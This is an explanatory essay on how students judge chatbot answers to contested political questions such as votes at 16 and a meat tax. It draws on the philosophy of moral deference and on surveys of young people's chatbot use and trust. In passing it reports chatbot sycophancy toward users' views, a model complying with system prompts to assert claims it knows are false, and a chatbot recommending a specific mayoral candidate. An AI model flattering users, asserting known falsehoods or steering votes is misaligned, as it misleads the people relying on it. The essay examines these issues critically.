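# How Students Decide Whether to Trust Chatbot Answers on Contested Political Questions

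## What a student is judging when a chatbot answers a political question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary prose. Students use them for schoolwork, and some also ask them about politics. Some political questions are factual, such as the date of an election. A contested political question is a question of public policy on which informed people disagree, at least partly because they weigh values differently. More facts may narrow that kind of disagreement without ending it.

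Whether the voting age should fall to 16 is a good example, and it is currently under debate in Britain. In Scotland and Wales, 16- and 17-year-olds can already vote in local elections and for their own parliaments, while those in England and Northern Ireland cannot vote at all (Huebner and Eichhorn, 2025, *Evidence and Good Practice on Lowering the Voting Age to 16*). The Representation of the People Bill would extend the vote to all of them (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026, *Votes at 16*). When the House of Lords debated the bill in November 2026, the government was accused of "gerrymandering the franchise", meaning reshaping the electorate to its own advantage (Llewelyn, 2026, *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to 16*).

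Suppose a 17-year-old in England asks a chatbot whether the voting age should be lowered to 16. A typical answer might be: "In Austria, 16- and 17-year-olds vote at higher rates than 18- to 20-year-olds. Lowering the voting age would probably raise turnout in Britain too. People who live with a government's decisions ought to have a say in choosing it. Together, these reasons outweigh worries about maturity."

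*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a research summary from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, contrasts a search engine's list of sources with a chatbot's "single, fluent answer". That fluency is part of what makes the invented answer hard to judge. The answer contains a factual claim, a prediction, a value premise and a way of weighing them, and a student who has checked one of these still has the others to check.

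### Four kinds of claim in one answer

The turnout claim is the easiest to check because official electoral lists record who voted. Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014), in *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?*, used these lists from two Austrian elections. In Vienna in 2010, they estimated turnout at 64.2% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 56.3% among 18- to 20-year-olds. In the small town of Krems in 2012, the figures were 56.3% and 46.3%. These results support the claim. But turnout across all ages was 67.6% in Vienna and 62.6% in Krems, so an opponent of the change could report, just as accurately, that the youngest voters in Krems turned out at a lower rate than the electorate as a whole. (In Vienna that gap was within sampling error.) The student therefore has to check which groups are being compared.

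Claims about lasting effects need more care. Eichhorn and Huebner (2025), in *Longer‐Term Effects of Voting at Age 16*, surveyed 863 people aged 16 to 31 in Scotland after the 2021 Scottish Parliament election. Respondents whose first chance to vote came at 16 or 17 had about twice the odds of reporting that they had voted, after adjustment for age, social class, political talk with family and friends, and some other factors. Doubling the odds raises turnout by less than double. If 60% of a group votes, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and doubling them to 3 gives a turnout of 75%. The figures are also self-reported, and Eichhorn and Huebner cannot fully separate the effect of an early first vote from the excitement of the 2014 independence referendum. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for votes at 16, includes no such caveats when it says in its *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026)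 that engaging younger voters "creates positive voting habits for the future". A chatbot that searches the web could cite either document.

A student can examine whether the Austrian conditions would recur in Britain, though no electoral list can confirm that turnout would rise there. Zeglovits and Aichholzer point out that Austria paired the lower voting age with an awareness campaign and a stronger place for civic education in schools. Confrontations Europe (2026), a think tank, adds that voting at 16 has since lost its novelty in Austria. It also notes that 42% of 16- to 24-year-olds in Vienna cannot vote because they lack Austrian citizenship, which may dampen interest among classmates who can.

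Students should treat predictions about who would win the same way. Huebner and Eichhorn think the reform is unlikely to change election results, since 16- and 17-year-olds make up under 3% of the population aged 16 and over. They outnumbered the winner's majority in only 88 of 650 constituencies in 2017, and even there they would all have had to vote for the same candidate to change the result. The argument is strong, but majorities change between elections, so a student should look for a newer count.

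*Voters at 16* (Trippass, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, sets out the premise that people who live with a government's decisions should help to choose it, alongside critics' rival premise that voters should be mature and informed enough. These are premises rather than findings, and a student can test them by applying them to other cases. If being affected by policy is enough, 12-year-olds qualify to vote. If maturity is the condition, it is odd that, as Huebner and Eichhorn note, the law neither tests adults nor takes the vote from older people whose abilities decline.

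The maturity argument also includes a factual claim. Huebner and Eichhorn cite research in which 16- and 17-year-olds picked the party closest to their own views about as well as older voters did. A student can look up that research but will still have to decide whether the right to vote should depend on competence.

The invented answer's conclusion depends largely on the word "outweigh", which expresses a judgement about how much each consideration matters. Someone could accept the Austrian figures, expect higher turnout, agree that affected people deserve a say, and still oppose the bill because they think a governing party should not change who can vote when it may gain by doing so. Such judgements can also look like research findings. Huebner and Eichhorn conclude that arguments from inclusion and from measured outcomes are "overall more coherent" than arguments from maturity. Their view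 deserves attention because they are specialists, but it is a judgement about arguments, not a measurement like Zeglovits and Aichholzer's turnout figures. A student can check the weighing by giving the considerations different weights and seeing whether the verdict changes, or by asking for the best case for keeping the age at 18.

### How a chatbot produces the answer

A large language model generates the answer. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) describes such models as programs that predict the most probable continuation of a text, using patterns learned from vast collections of writing. A student cannot inspect those collections but can notice that they end at a certain date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge, so without a web search it would have no reliable information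 about the Lords debate in November.

Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a related step, in which the company rewards responses that reflect chosen values and traits, aiming for Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth. Students can read that stated aim but can't see the ratings, and Atkinson and Saproza consider the effect of such training on a chatbot's voting advice "all but impossible to trace". Training on ratings may also cause sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold, because it rewards agreement if raters favour answers that agree with them.

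Voting advice websites, which match users to parties, show what a traceable answer looks like. One common method scores each party *j* as follows:

$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is the party's position and *w* is how much the voter cares about the issue. If a voter stands at 8 on an 11-point scale and gives the issue an importance of 4, a party that stands at 6 loses 8 points. Anyone can redo this calculation, but a student has no comparable one to redo for a chatbot's verdict on the voting age.

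The company's own instructions come next. They include the system prompt, which is text that the company places ahead of the user's question. Anthropic publishes Claude's main system prompt, which calls for caution about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and for a fair overview of existing positions instead. A chatbot that follows it would often omit the final "outweigh". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a longer public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and the *Model Spec* is partly a target that current models do not fully meet.

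Published instructions are incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, questioned Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt. The model described further blocks of instructions, including guidelines on web search and citation. The only evidence for these blocks is the model's own account, though it did describe a rule that the public text lacks. Other organisations can also build chatbots on the same models and add instructions that users never see. This matters because Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 model more likely than recent Claude models, in some conditions, to comply with system prompts asking it to assert "claims it knows to be false".

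When a chatbot searches the web, it retrieves pages, adds their text to the model's input and usually links some of them in the answer. These links are probably the most useful thing a student can see, because they lead to sources outside the chatbot. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections, two Claude models searched 92% and 95% of the time. Those prompts covered topics such as candidates, dates and voting procedures, so the rates may not hold for a question about what the voting age should be. A link also doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence beside it, which is a question for audits of accuracy and bias.

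The last factor that shapes an answer is the user's own wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude supplied voter guides and then advised a vote for Karen Bass for mayor. Similarly, a student who asks why 16-year-olds deserve the vote has requested one side of the case. Students can see the question they just typed but may forget what they typed last month, which can still affect answers through memory and custom instructions. OpenAI lists both among the features that surround its model, and they can give two classmates different answers to the same question.

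### Trust, reliance, deference and persuasion

Trust is a person's belief that they can accept a source's answers, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a voter-information chatbot rated its answers as trustworthy and unbiased. Such a rating does not show whether the trust is calibrated, meaning high where the chatbot is reliable and low where it is not.

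Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or accepting it. A student who pastes the Austrian turnout figure into an essay without opening the link relies on the chatbot, whatever trust rating they would give it. A student with a deadline the next day can easily end up relying heavily on a chatbot they don't trust much.

A student can form an opinion through deference or persuasion. Suppose two students, Ruth and Owen, read the invented answer and come to support votes at 16. Ruth defers to the chatbot, adopting the view because the chatbot reached it, without judging the reasons herself. Persuasion is a change of view caused by the arguments, facts or framing that a source presents. Owen is persuaded because he changes his mind after looking at the turnout comparison and deciding that being affected by policy matters more to him than maturity does.

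A survey would count Ruth and Owen alike. But if the chatbot reversed its verdict next week and gave no new reasons, only Ruth would have reason to change her mind. If the Austrian figures turned out to be wrong, Owen would be the one who had to reconsider. Owen's persuasion still rests on some deference about facts, since he probably took the turnout figures on the chatbot's word. Persuasion isn't automatically better than deference either, because a one-sided choice of comparison can also persuade.

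There is some evidence that people can become more confident in these conversations without learning more. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations in which 152 participants discussed issues such as crime and unemployment in the US or India with a tutoring chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Participants' confidence rose more when more of the chatbot's text was explanation, and signs of reflection in their writing accounted for only part of that link. Their gains in knowledge, however, appeared to depend entirely on their own mental effort. Furniturewala and colleagues inferred reflection and effort from word use, which is a rough measure, so the result is only suggestive. It fits the possibility that someone like Ruth could finish a conversation surer of her view but no better informed.

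### Why results from adults may not carry over

Most experiments on chatbots and politics recruit adults. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults about their use of chatbots, and the experiment in California and Texas included only people old enough to vote, so the 17-year-old in the example would have been too young for both.

Age might matter because political habits are still forming at 17. Eichhorn and Huebner describe political behaviour as something people learn from parents, friends and school. In their Scottish survey, respondents who had recently talked with family about how Scotland is governed had two and a half to three times the odds of saying they had voted. This is a correlation about turnout, not chatbots. Still, a 20-year-old who has just moved to a new city may have fewer people nearby to dispute a chatbot's answer than a 17-year-old who lives at home.

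Students also differ in their schooling. Huebner and Eichhorn report that in Germany and England young people on academic tracks vote more than those in vocational education, so results from university students may not apply to apprentices of the same age.

The effect of unsettled views is harder to predict. A student with no firm opinion on the voting age has less to weigh against a chatbot's verdict and might be swayed more than an adult would. But the student might also drop the new opinion after the next argument with a friend. The research on party choice gives reason not to assume that 17-year-olds simply have worse judgment.

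Teenagers may also get a different product from adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets extra principles for users aged 13 to 17 and describes a system that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage version when it is unsure. The topics singled out for extra care include self-harm, sexual roleplay and dangerous activities, but not politics. Teenagers may well get the same answer about the voting age as adults, but an experiment on adults cannot confirm that.

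## When it is reasonable to defer on a question of values

Judging whether a student was right to trust a chatbot's answer requires first deciding whether the question had a right answer. Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots, because they have to choose which questions to present as settled and which as open.

### Which questions to treat as open

A teacher can endorse an answer, which is called directive teaching, or set out the positions and stay neutral, which is called nondirective teaching. Disagreement alone is not enough reason to stay neutral. A few people deny that the Holocaust happened, but a history teacher should still teach that it did.

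Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, defended a stricter rule called the epistemic criterion in 2008. Under this rule, a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing answers to it without going against reason, regardless of how many people disagree. Hand still defends the rule in *Revisited* (2026), despite objections to it.

The main alternative is the political criterion, which educators associate with the American researcher Diana Hess. Under this criterion, a policy question is open if parties, courts, legislatures or campaigners are contesting it in democratic politics. Teachers who follow this rule don't have to decide which of their fellow citizens are being unreasonable, and their students practise arguments they will meet as voters. The drawback is that politicians can open a question just by disputing the answer, or close it by agreeing with each other.

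The two criteria lead to different conclusions about a meat tax in a country where no party or campaign has proposed one. The political criterion gives no reason to teach the question as open, because it is not a live political issue there. Hand's criterion does, because there are respectable arguments on both sides about animal suffering, food prices and farmers' incomes. The political criterion works even less well if teachers extend it to factual questions, since human-caused climate change would then be an open question wherever a large party denied it. Bezalel finds the same weakness with conspiracy theories in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*. He argues that neither counting how many people hold each view nor looking to politics helps a teacher handle these theories, and that Hand's criterion is necessary but not enough.

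Other philosophers want to limit Hand's rule or drop the search for a single rule. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, defends Hand's rule for "momentous propositions", roughly those it matters a great deal to get right, but rejects two of Hand's arguments for it. Public-reason liberals, who think the state should act only on grounds that reasonable citizens can share, would apply the rule only within the range such citizens accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that their own reasons favour applying it without that limit. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, doubts that one rule could suit every context.

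Chatbot developers make the same choice for users in many countries at once, and the political criterion could lead them to a different decision in each country. Hand's rule is more useful for judging a student's trust, because under it, whether a question is open depends on reasons the student can examine. It also implies that a student shouldn't infer much from a chatbot's tone, since a neutral answer may only reflect a developer's caution and a confident answer doesn't show that the question is settled.

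### What a student loses by deferring

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. He is content to depend on the map but thinks something is wrong with depending on the morals app, even if there are moral truths for it to report. Chatbots are now similar enough to that app for his distinctions to be useful.

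Suppose a student, Priya, asks a chatbot whether the government should tax meat. She might take its word that cattle can suffer, or that a tax would cut sales. Howell calls this empirical deference and sees nothing wrong with it in ordinary cases. Or she might say that she cares about both animals and poor families' food bills, and ask which should matter more given her own values. This is derivative deference, in which the adviser works out what follows from values the student already holds. It troubles Howell somewhat, and more so if Priya can't tell which of her values went into the result. Foundational deference troubles him most. It would occur if Priya had no view on whether animal suffering should count in tax policy, and came to think it should simply because the chatbot's answer included that premise.

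On Hills's account in *Moral Testimony* (2013), Priya might learn a moral truth from the chatbot, but she wouldn't gain moral understanding, which is a grasp of why the truth holds. Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities. If eating meat is wrong, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and put it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both in a similar case that nobody has explained to her. People acquire these abilities by practice, much as they learn to swim, and being told the answer gives them no practice.

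Hills values understanding partly because it helps people answer later questions. She also thinks it affects how admirable an action is. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

She makes an exception for children, who may trust moral testimony, and for some adults who have reason to think their own judgement is poor. One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. The women had noticed things that Peter tended to miss. Priya has no similar reason to think a chatbot sees what she misses about the value of animals or of cheap food. She is also too old for the exception for young children, who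 Howell says must defer to become moral agents at all.

Hills, however, objects to "pure" moral testimony, a verdict given without reasons, and chatbots usually give reasons. A student who works through those reasons is taking advice, which Hills does not object to. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can produce moral understanding if the exchange is cooperative rather than deferential. Raising objections with a chatbot might count as cooperative. But a student can just as easily read only the conclusion, and some users do let a chatbot judge for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, describes conversations of roughly 10 to more than 200 exchanges in which people asked an AI to approve their spending, dating and career choices. They frequently adopted its standards as their own without independent moral reasoning.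 These conversations were about personal matters, so they don't show how often students do the same with political questions.

Howell thinks the harm is instead that a judgement taken from someone else may not fit with a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs, as he thinks good character requires. Hills replies that adopting a true judgement could be a first step, and that the person could bring it together with the rest later. Hills seems right, so a teacher may learn more from what a student can do with a view a month after the conversation than from how the student first came to hold it.

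### An adviser whose record nobody can check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath compares two cases. A driver turns left on the advice of his wife, who has a better sense of direction, and nobody finds this odd. Another man knows the same facts about farming as his wife. Eating meat seems fine to him, but he believes it is wrong because she says so. McGrath calls this pure moral deference, because the wife offers no extra facts, only supposedly better moral judgement. Such deference seems odd, which is a puzzle for anyone who thinks, as McGrath does, that moral questions have correct answers. If they do, some people are presumably better at finding them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a physicist.

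McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, concludes that deferring on moral questions can be appropriate and can even give people knowledge, though it leaves them unable to supply the reasons that others expect of them. The harder problem is finding an expert. In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she says that anyone can check a weather forecaster by going outside, but there is no similar way to check the utilitarian Peter Singer against the Kantian Christine Korsgaard. People have to use their own moral judgement, so they tend to see good judgement in those who already agree with them.

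Chatbots make this problem worse because a sycophantic one would pass that test with almost everyone. Two students with opposite views on a meat tax could each conclude that it has good moral judgment.

McGrath describes one way to build a track record on questions of values. If you have often disagreed with someone and usually come round to their view after reflection, you have some reason to trust them the next time you disagree. This is harder with a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so disagreements would be rare. The student would also have to reflect independently of the chatbot, and the developer may replace the model before the record gets long.

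Howell thinks people overstate the problem. You could test an adviser on questions you judge well and then rely on it for others. People trust scientists whose records they could never assess, because universities and journals vouch for them. And if every source needed a proven record before anyone could learn from it, nobody would know anything. These are good replies for human advisers but weaker ones for chatbots. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) notes that a model can do impressively at one task and fail unexpectedly at a closely related one, so a chatbot's sensible advice about apologising to a friend is weak evidence that its advice on tax policy is sound. Hills also observes that nobody accredits moral experts. The developer might vouch for its chatbot's values, but it has a commercial interest in people trusting its product.

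Hills also argues in favour of deferring that doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply to one's own judgement too. Priya's moral sense has passed no independent test either. That would leave her and the chatbot roughly level on values, even if it is much more accurate about cattle. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the general unease about moral deference as unease about deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. Sometimes a student might even rank a chatbot below herself. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues that supporters of gender equality can now reasonably deny that they are as likely to be wrong as their opponents. A student could take the same attitude to a chatbot that argued against votes for women.

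Deferring on a question of values can be troubling even when the source is reliable. Howell imagines forgetting all his values and then discovering that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would seem odd to readopt the belief on that basis, even though he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying or of being a worse judge. If he is right, there would still be some reason to worry about deferring to a chatbot with a proven record on values.

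### The case for deferring anyway

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. If an adviser is more likely than you to get a moral question right, deferring lowers that risk, so it can be admirable and even obligatory. Someone who refuses because she wants to act on reasons she understands is putting her own understanding ahead of the people her mistake would harm.

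Suppose Priya expects to get questions like the meat tax wrong 40% of the time, and expects the adviser to get them wrong 20% of the time. Deferring would halve her risk of error. She doesn't need to be sure about the adviser's error rate. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is 30%, which is still lower than her own 40%. So the lack of a checkable record does not by itself refute Enoch. But Priya has no basis for any of these numbers. If the 50% were 70%, the average would be 40%, and she would gain nothing by deferring.

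The argument is also strongest when someone must act and a mistake would hurt others. A voter on the day of a referendum, unlike a student preparing for a class discussion, cannot wait and read more. But Howell separates acting on advice from believing it, so even this voter could vote as the chatbot suggests and still consider herself undecided.

Deferring makes more sense when a person's own judgement is compromised, and McGrath gives the example of someone with a stake in the outcome. If Priya's parents raise cattle, she has good reason to seek an adviser who doesn't share that interest. But she then needs the best case against her own side from a chatbot, and she can get that without accepting its verdict.

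Enoch agrees that moral deference seems "fishy". He thinks it seems so because moral judgements usually come with emotions directed at the particular thing that is good or bad, rather than at the abstract thought that something here is wrong. Priya could accept on authority that a meat tax is unjust and feel nothing for the families who would pay it.

A student can reasonably defer to a chatbot on facts to the extent that its factual record is good. She can also reasonably ask it what her own stated values imply, if she can see which values it used and can repeat the question with different weights. There is little support for adopting a new value because it appeared in an answer. Even Enoch's argument offers little, because it depends on an expert whom the student has no way to identify.

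### Scoring trust in factual claims

On factual claims, researchers can test whether a student's trust is calibrated. Karnatak and colleagues report that they often do this through behaviour, asking whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Discernment puts the idea into one number:

$$\text{Discernment} = \frac{\text{correct claims accepted}}{\text{all correct claims}} - \frac{\text{wrong claims accepted}}{\text{all wrong claims}}$$

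Suppose a chatbot makes 20 factual claims about a meat tax, 14 correct and 6 wrong, and three students decide which to accept. A student who accepts every correct claim and no wrong ones scores 1.

| Student | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Discernment | Share of accepted claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | 70% |
| B | 12 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 0.86 − 0.33 = 0.52 | 86% |
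| C | 7 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 70% |

Student A accepts everything a chatbot says. Student C has become suspicious of chatbots and accepts only half as much, rejecting correct and wrong claims at the same rate. C ends up with half as many false beliefs as A, but also half as many true ones. A warning that only lowers trust could therefore make students like A behave like C without helping them tell correct claims from wrong ones.

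A simple count of right decisions would not show this. A decides correctly on 14 of the 20 claims, B on 16 and C on 10, so A looks nearly as good as B, but only because most of the claims happened to be correct. Discernment avoids that problem, but it is unstable when there are few wrong claims. If B had accepted one more wrong claim, B's score would have dropped from 0.52 to 0.36, so a test needs many more than six wrong claims.

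It also doesn't show why the student accepted a claim. Karnatak and colleagues point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, and another because something in the interface encouraged it. B might have checked the sources, or might just tend to believe sentences with numbers in them, which happened to lead to the right answer this time.

### What to observe on questions of value

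Measuring students' discernment requires an answer key that marks each claim correct or wrong. A researcher can check the claim that a meat tax cut sales in some country by looking up the figures. But to mark the premise that animal suffering should count for more than cheap food, the researcher could rely only on their own values, so the score would measure how much a student agrees with the researcher. A colleague with the opposite values would reverse the key, and every student's score would change sign, for example from 0.52 to −0.52.

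Even if moral questions have correct answers, as McGrath holds, researchers can't use the score when nobody can independently identify the correct answer. They can still use it for value claims that are not open on Hand's criterion. For example, they could mark a chatbot wrong for saying that slavery was acceptable. The outcome of the dispute about what to teach as controversial therefore determines which of a chatbot's value claims researchers can score.

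For the rest, researchers have to look at how the student reached the view. They can, for example, check whether the student considered the serious positions. They could list the main positions on a meat tax in advance, with the best reason for each, and see which ones appear in the student's notes or essay. They would again have to decide which positions are serious, though people on different sides could draw up the list together. A student can also mention every position without weighing any of them, particularly if a chatbot wrote the notes.

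A better sign is whether students can give reasons of their own, and the abilities Hills describes can be turned fairly directly into a test. With the chatbot closed, the student explains the view in their own words and applies the same reasons to a case the chatbot never mentioned. For example, a student who supports a meat tax because of animal suffering could say what that reason implies about leather or cheap eggs. Hills counts only correct explanations of true conclusions as understanding. A marker can't require that on an open question, but can judge whether the reasons are relevant and whether the student uses them consistently.

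This kind of test favours fluent students. McGrath thinks people can know moral truths they absorbed from those around them without being able to say why they are true, so an inarticulate student could know such a truth and still fail. A student could also pass after hearing only one side from the chatbot, provided they had learned it well.

Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, whatever first prompted it. Researchers could also test for this by trying the test that separated Ruth from Owen on real students, telling them that the chatbot has reversed its verdict and seeing who changes their mind. Those who do were probably deferring. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) similarly distinguish people convinced by a chatbot's reasons from people who defer to it. In the first of their three studies, participants rated human advisers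 as more trustworthy but were persuaded just as much by language models' advice on everyday moral dilemmas, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the advice's influence. The reversed verdict can also mislead researchers, since a student who never changes their mind about anything would look like an independent thinker.

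## Surveys of young people's use of chatbots and trust in them

Surveys can estimate how many young people use chatbots, what they use them for, and how much they say they trust the answers, but they can't separate deference from persuasion. The results vary a lot with the question. In the United States, most teenagers use chatbots and about half have used them for schoolwork, but only about a fifth have used them to get news.

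### Any use, and use for schoolwork

The most detailed figures on teenagers come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports its survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 from September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% said yes when asked whether they "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai.

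The Pew Research Center (2026) then asked teenagers who said they had used a chatbot about a list of possible purposes. Among all teenagers, 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 19% to get news. Among chatbot users alone, the figures were 89%, 85% and 30%. A headline could accurately give either 54% or 85% for schoolwork, depending on which group it described.

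The 54% includes a lot of light use. Only 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some and 23% a little. Of all teenagers, 48% had used one to research a topic for school, which is probably where a contested political question would come up most often. But Pew didn't ask which topics, so the share who researched political questions is unknown.

More recent figures from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, are higher. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, and that nearly three-quarters of children have used a chatbot by age 13. Use may have grown since Pew's survey, and the difference in wording may also matter. A child who tried a chatbot once "has used" one but might not say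 they "ever use" one.

### Use for news and politics

Several 2026 surveys, mostly of adults, asked about news or politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on an international survey of news habits. In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) polled people in Scotland, including 16- and 17-year-olds, in the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. *How AI is shaping elections*, a London School of Economics article by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), reports their survey of 2,137 UK adults. The newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), reported a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters.

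| Survey | Group | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Had ever used a chatbot to get news | 19% |
| Reuters Institute | International, 18–24 | Used a chatbot for news weekly | 17% |
| Luxton and colleagues | Scotland, 16–24 | Used AI often or very often for information about the election | 16% |
| Luxton and colleagues | Scotland, 16–24 | Used a chatbot to help decide who to vote for | 13% |
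| caucusai | US registered voters under 35 | Were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 21% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | UK adults of all ages | Used chatbots to find political information | 20% |

The percentages are close together, but they measure different things. Pew's 19% includes teenagers who asked a chatbot for news only once. The Reuters Institute's 17% covers only weekly users, so Pew would probably have found a smaller share if it had asked about weekly use. The 21% is the share of voters who intended to consult a chatbot. Some of them will not have done so, and other voters will have read an AI summary above their search results without planning to use a chatbot. In the same poll, 62% of voters of all ages said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates.

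Two surveys that asked broader questions found higher use. The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), which surveyed 1,009 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 1,092 adults in February 2026, found that two-thirds of teenagers and adults never used AI for "news and information". About a third therefore did so at least occasionally, and the word "information" may account for much of the difference from Pew's 19%. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of 1,000 US adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% sometimes did. That is far more than the 15% of all voters in the caucusai poll who expected to ask a chatbot about candidates.

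Surveys disagree on whether political use of chatbots rises steadily as age falls, so it may not be highest among school students. The Reuters Institute found that use for news was about three times as common in its youngest age group as in its oldest. In Scotland, however, Luxton and colleagues found that 25- to 34-year-olds were more likely than 16- to 24-year-olds to use AI often for election information (25% against 16%). They give no sample size, so that gap could be partly chance. Yousefi and colleagues found no significant differences by age, but 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, so the older people in their sample may have been unusually keen on technology for their age.

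Political use seems to be growing. Yousefi and colleagues compare their 20% with the 9% who named chatbots as a source of political information in a 2024 UK election study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), though the two samples differ. Yousefi and colleagues found that the most common political use was fact-checking (36%), mostly of claims seen on social media, followed by looking up a specific political issue (34%). Only 4.5% had used AI to help them decide who to vote for. Of these uses, looking up an issue is closest to what a student does when asking whether the voting age should be lowered.

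When We All Vote and CIRCLE's *The 50 Million* (2026) surveyed 5,549 Americans aged 18 to 29 in January and February 2026. CIRCLE is a research centre on young people and civic life at Tufts University. Asked for their top three sources of information about what is going on in the world, 48% of respondents chose a news website or app, 39% Instagram, and 38% each YouTube and TikTok. The published ranking includes 14 named sources, among them Discord and Twitch, but no chatbots. Their absence is weak evidence about how many respondents used chatbots, because respondents chose from a list and would have had to type in anything missing from it. A fault in the survey let people choose more than three options, so the percentages may be too high.

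Young people in that survey also said what kinds of political information they rely on. Booth and Stetkiewicz (2026), in *Youth Are Likely to Vote in 2026*, report that 45% chose social media posts from political, advocacy or community organisations, 43% chose traditional news, and nearly a third chose conversations with family and friends. So even a student who asks a chatbot about politics will often hear about the same issue elsewhere, from people who may disagree with the chatbot's answer.

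### How much people say they trust chatbots

The most detailed figures on trust by topic come from adults. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults aged 19 to 93. Respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of information from six sources, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". On elections, 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, including 16% who trusted them very much. Trust was a little higher on public services (71%), climate change (70%), legal matters (69%) and health (67%), and much lower on personal relationships (38%). People trusted chatbots on elections less than they trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family, but more than social media or newspapers and television.

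The label "elections" is broad enough that one respondent may have been thinking of the date of the next election and another of whether a party's tax plans are fair. Students also made up only 4% of the sample, or about 80 people, and because each respondent rated two of the six topics, roughly 27 students would have answered about elections.

Younger adults were no more trusting of chatbots on elections than older adults. Among people with similar habits of use, each extra decade of age was associated with 12% higher odds of trust, or about 40% higher odds for a 50-year-old than for a 20-year-old, although the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be close to zero. Regular use was much more strongly associated with trust. People who used chatbots at least weekly had more than three times the odds of trusting them on elections.

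The Reuters Institute found far less trust. Only 20% of its respondents trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The surveys covered different countries and asked about different things, and differences in their samples may explain part of the gap if chatbot users are more trusting than other people. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that put the UK figure at 58%, and they acknowledge that their sample probably knew these tools better than the general public.

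The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users, which fits this explanation. About one respondent in ten uses chatbots for news weekly. If users made up the same share here, the two figures would average about 20%. So the overall figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get their news from chatbots.

Neither study shows whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. The Reuters Institute thinks trust plays an important part in whether people choose to use chatbots for news. The Media Insight Project suggests that low use could contribute to distrust. Students who use a chatbot only because a teacher told them to would make a useful comparison, since their use doesn't depend on already trusting it.

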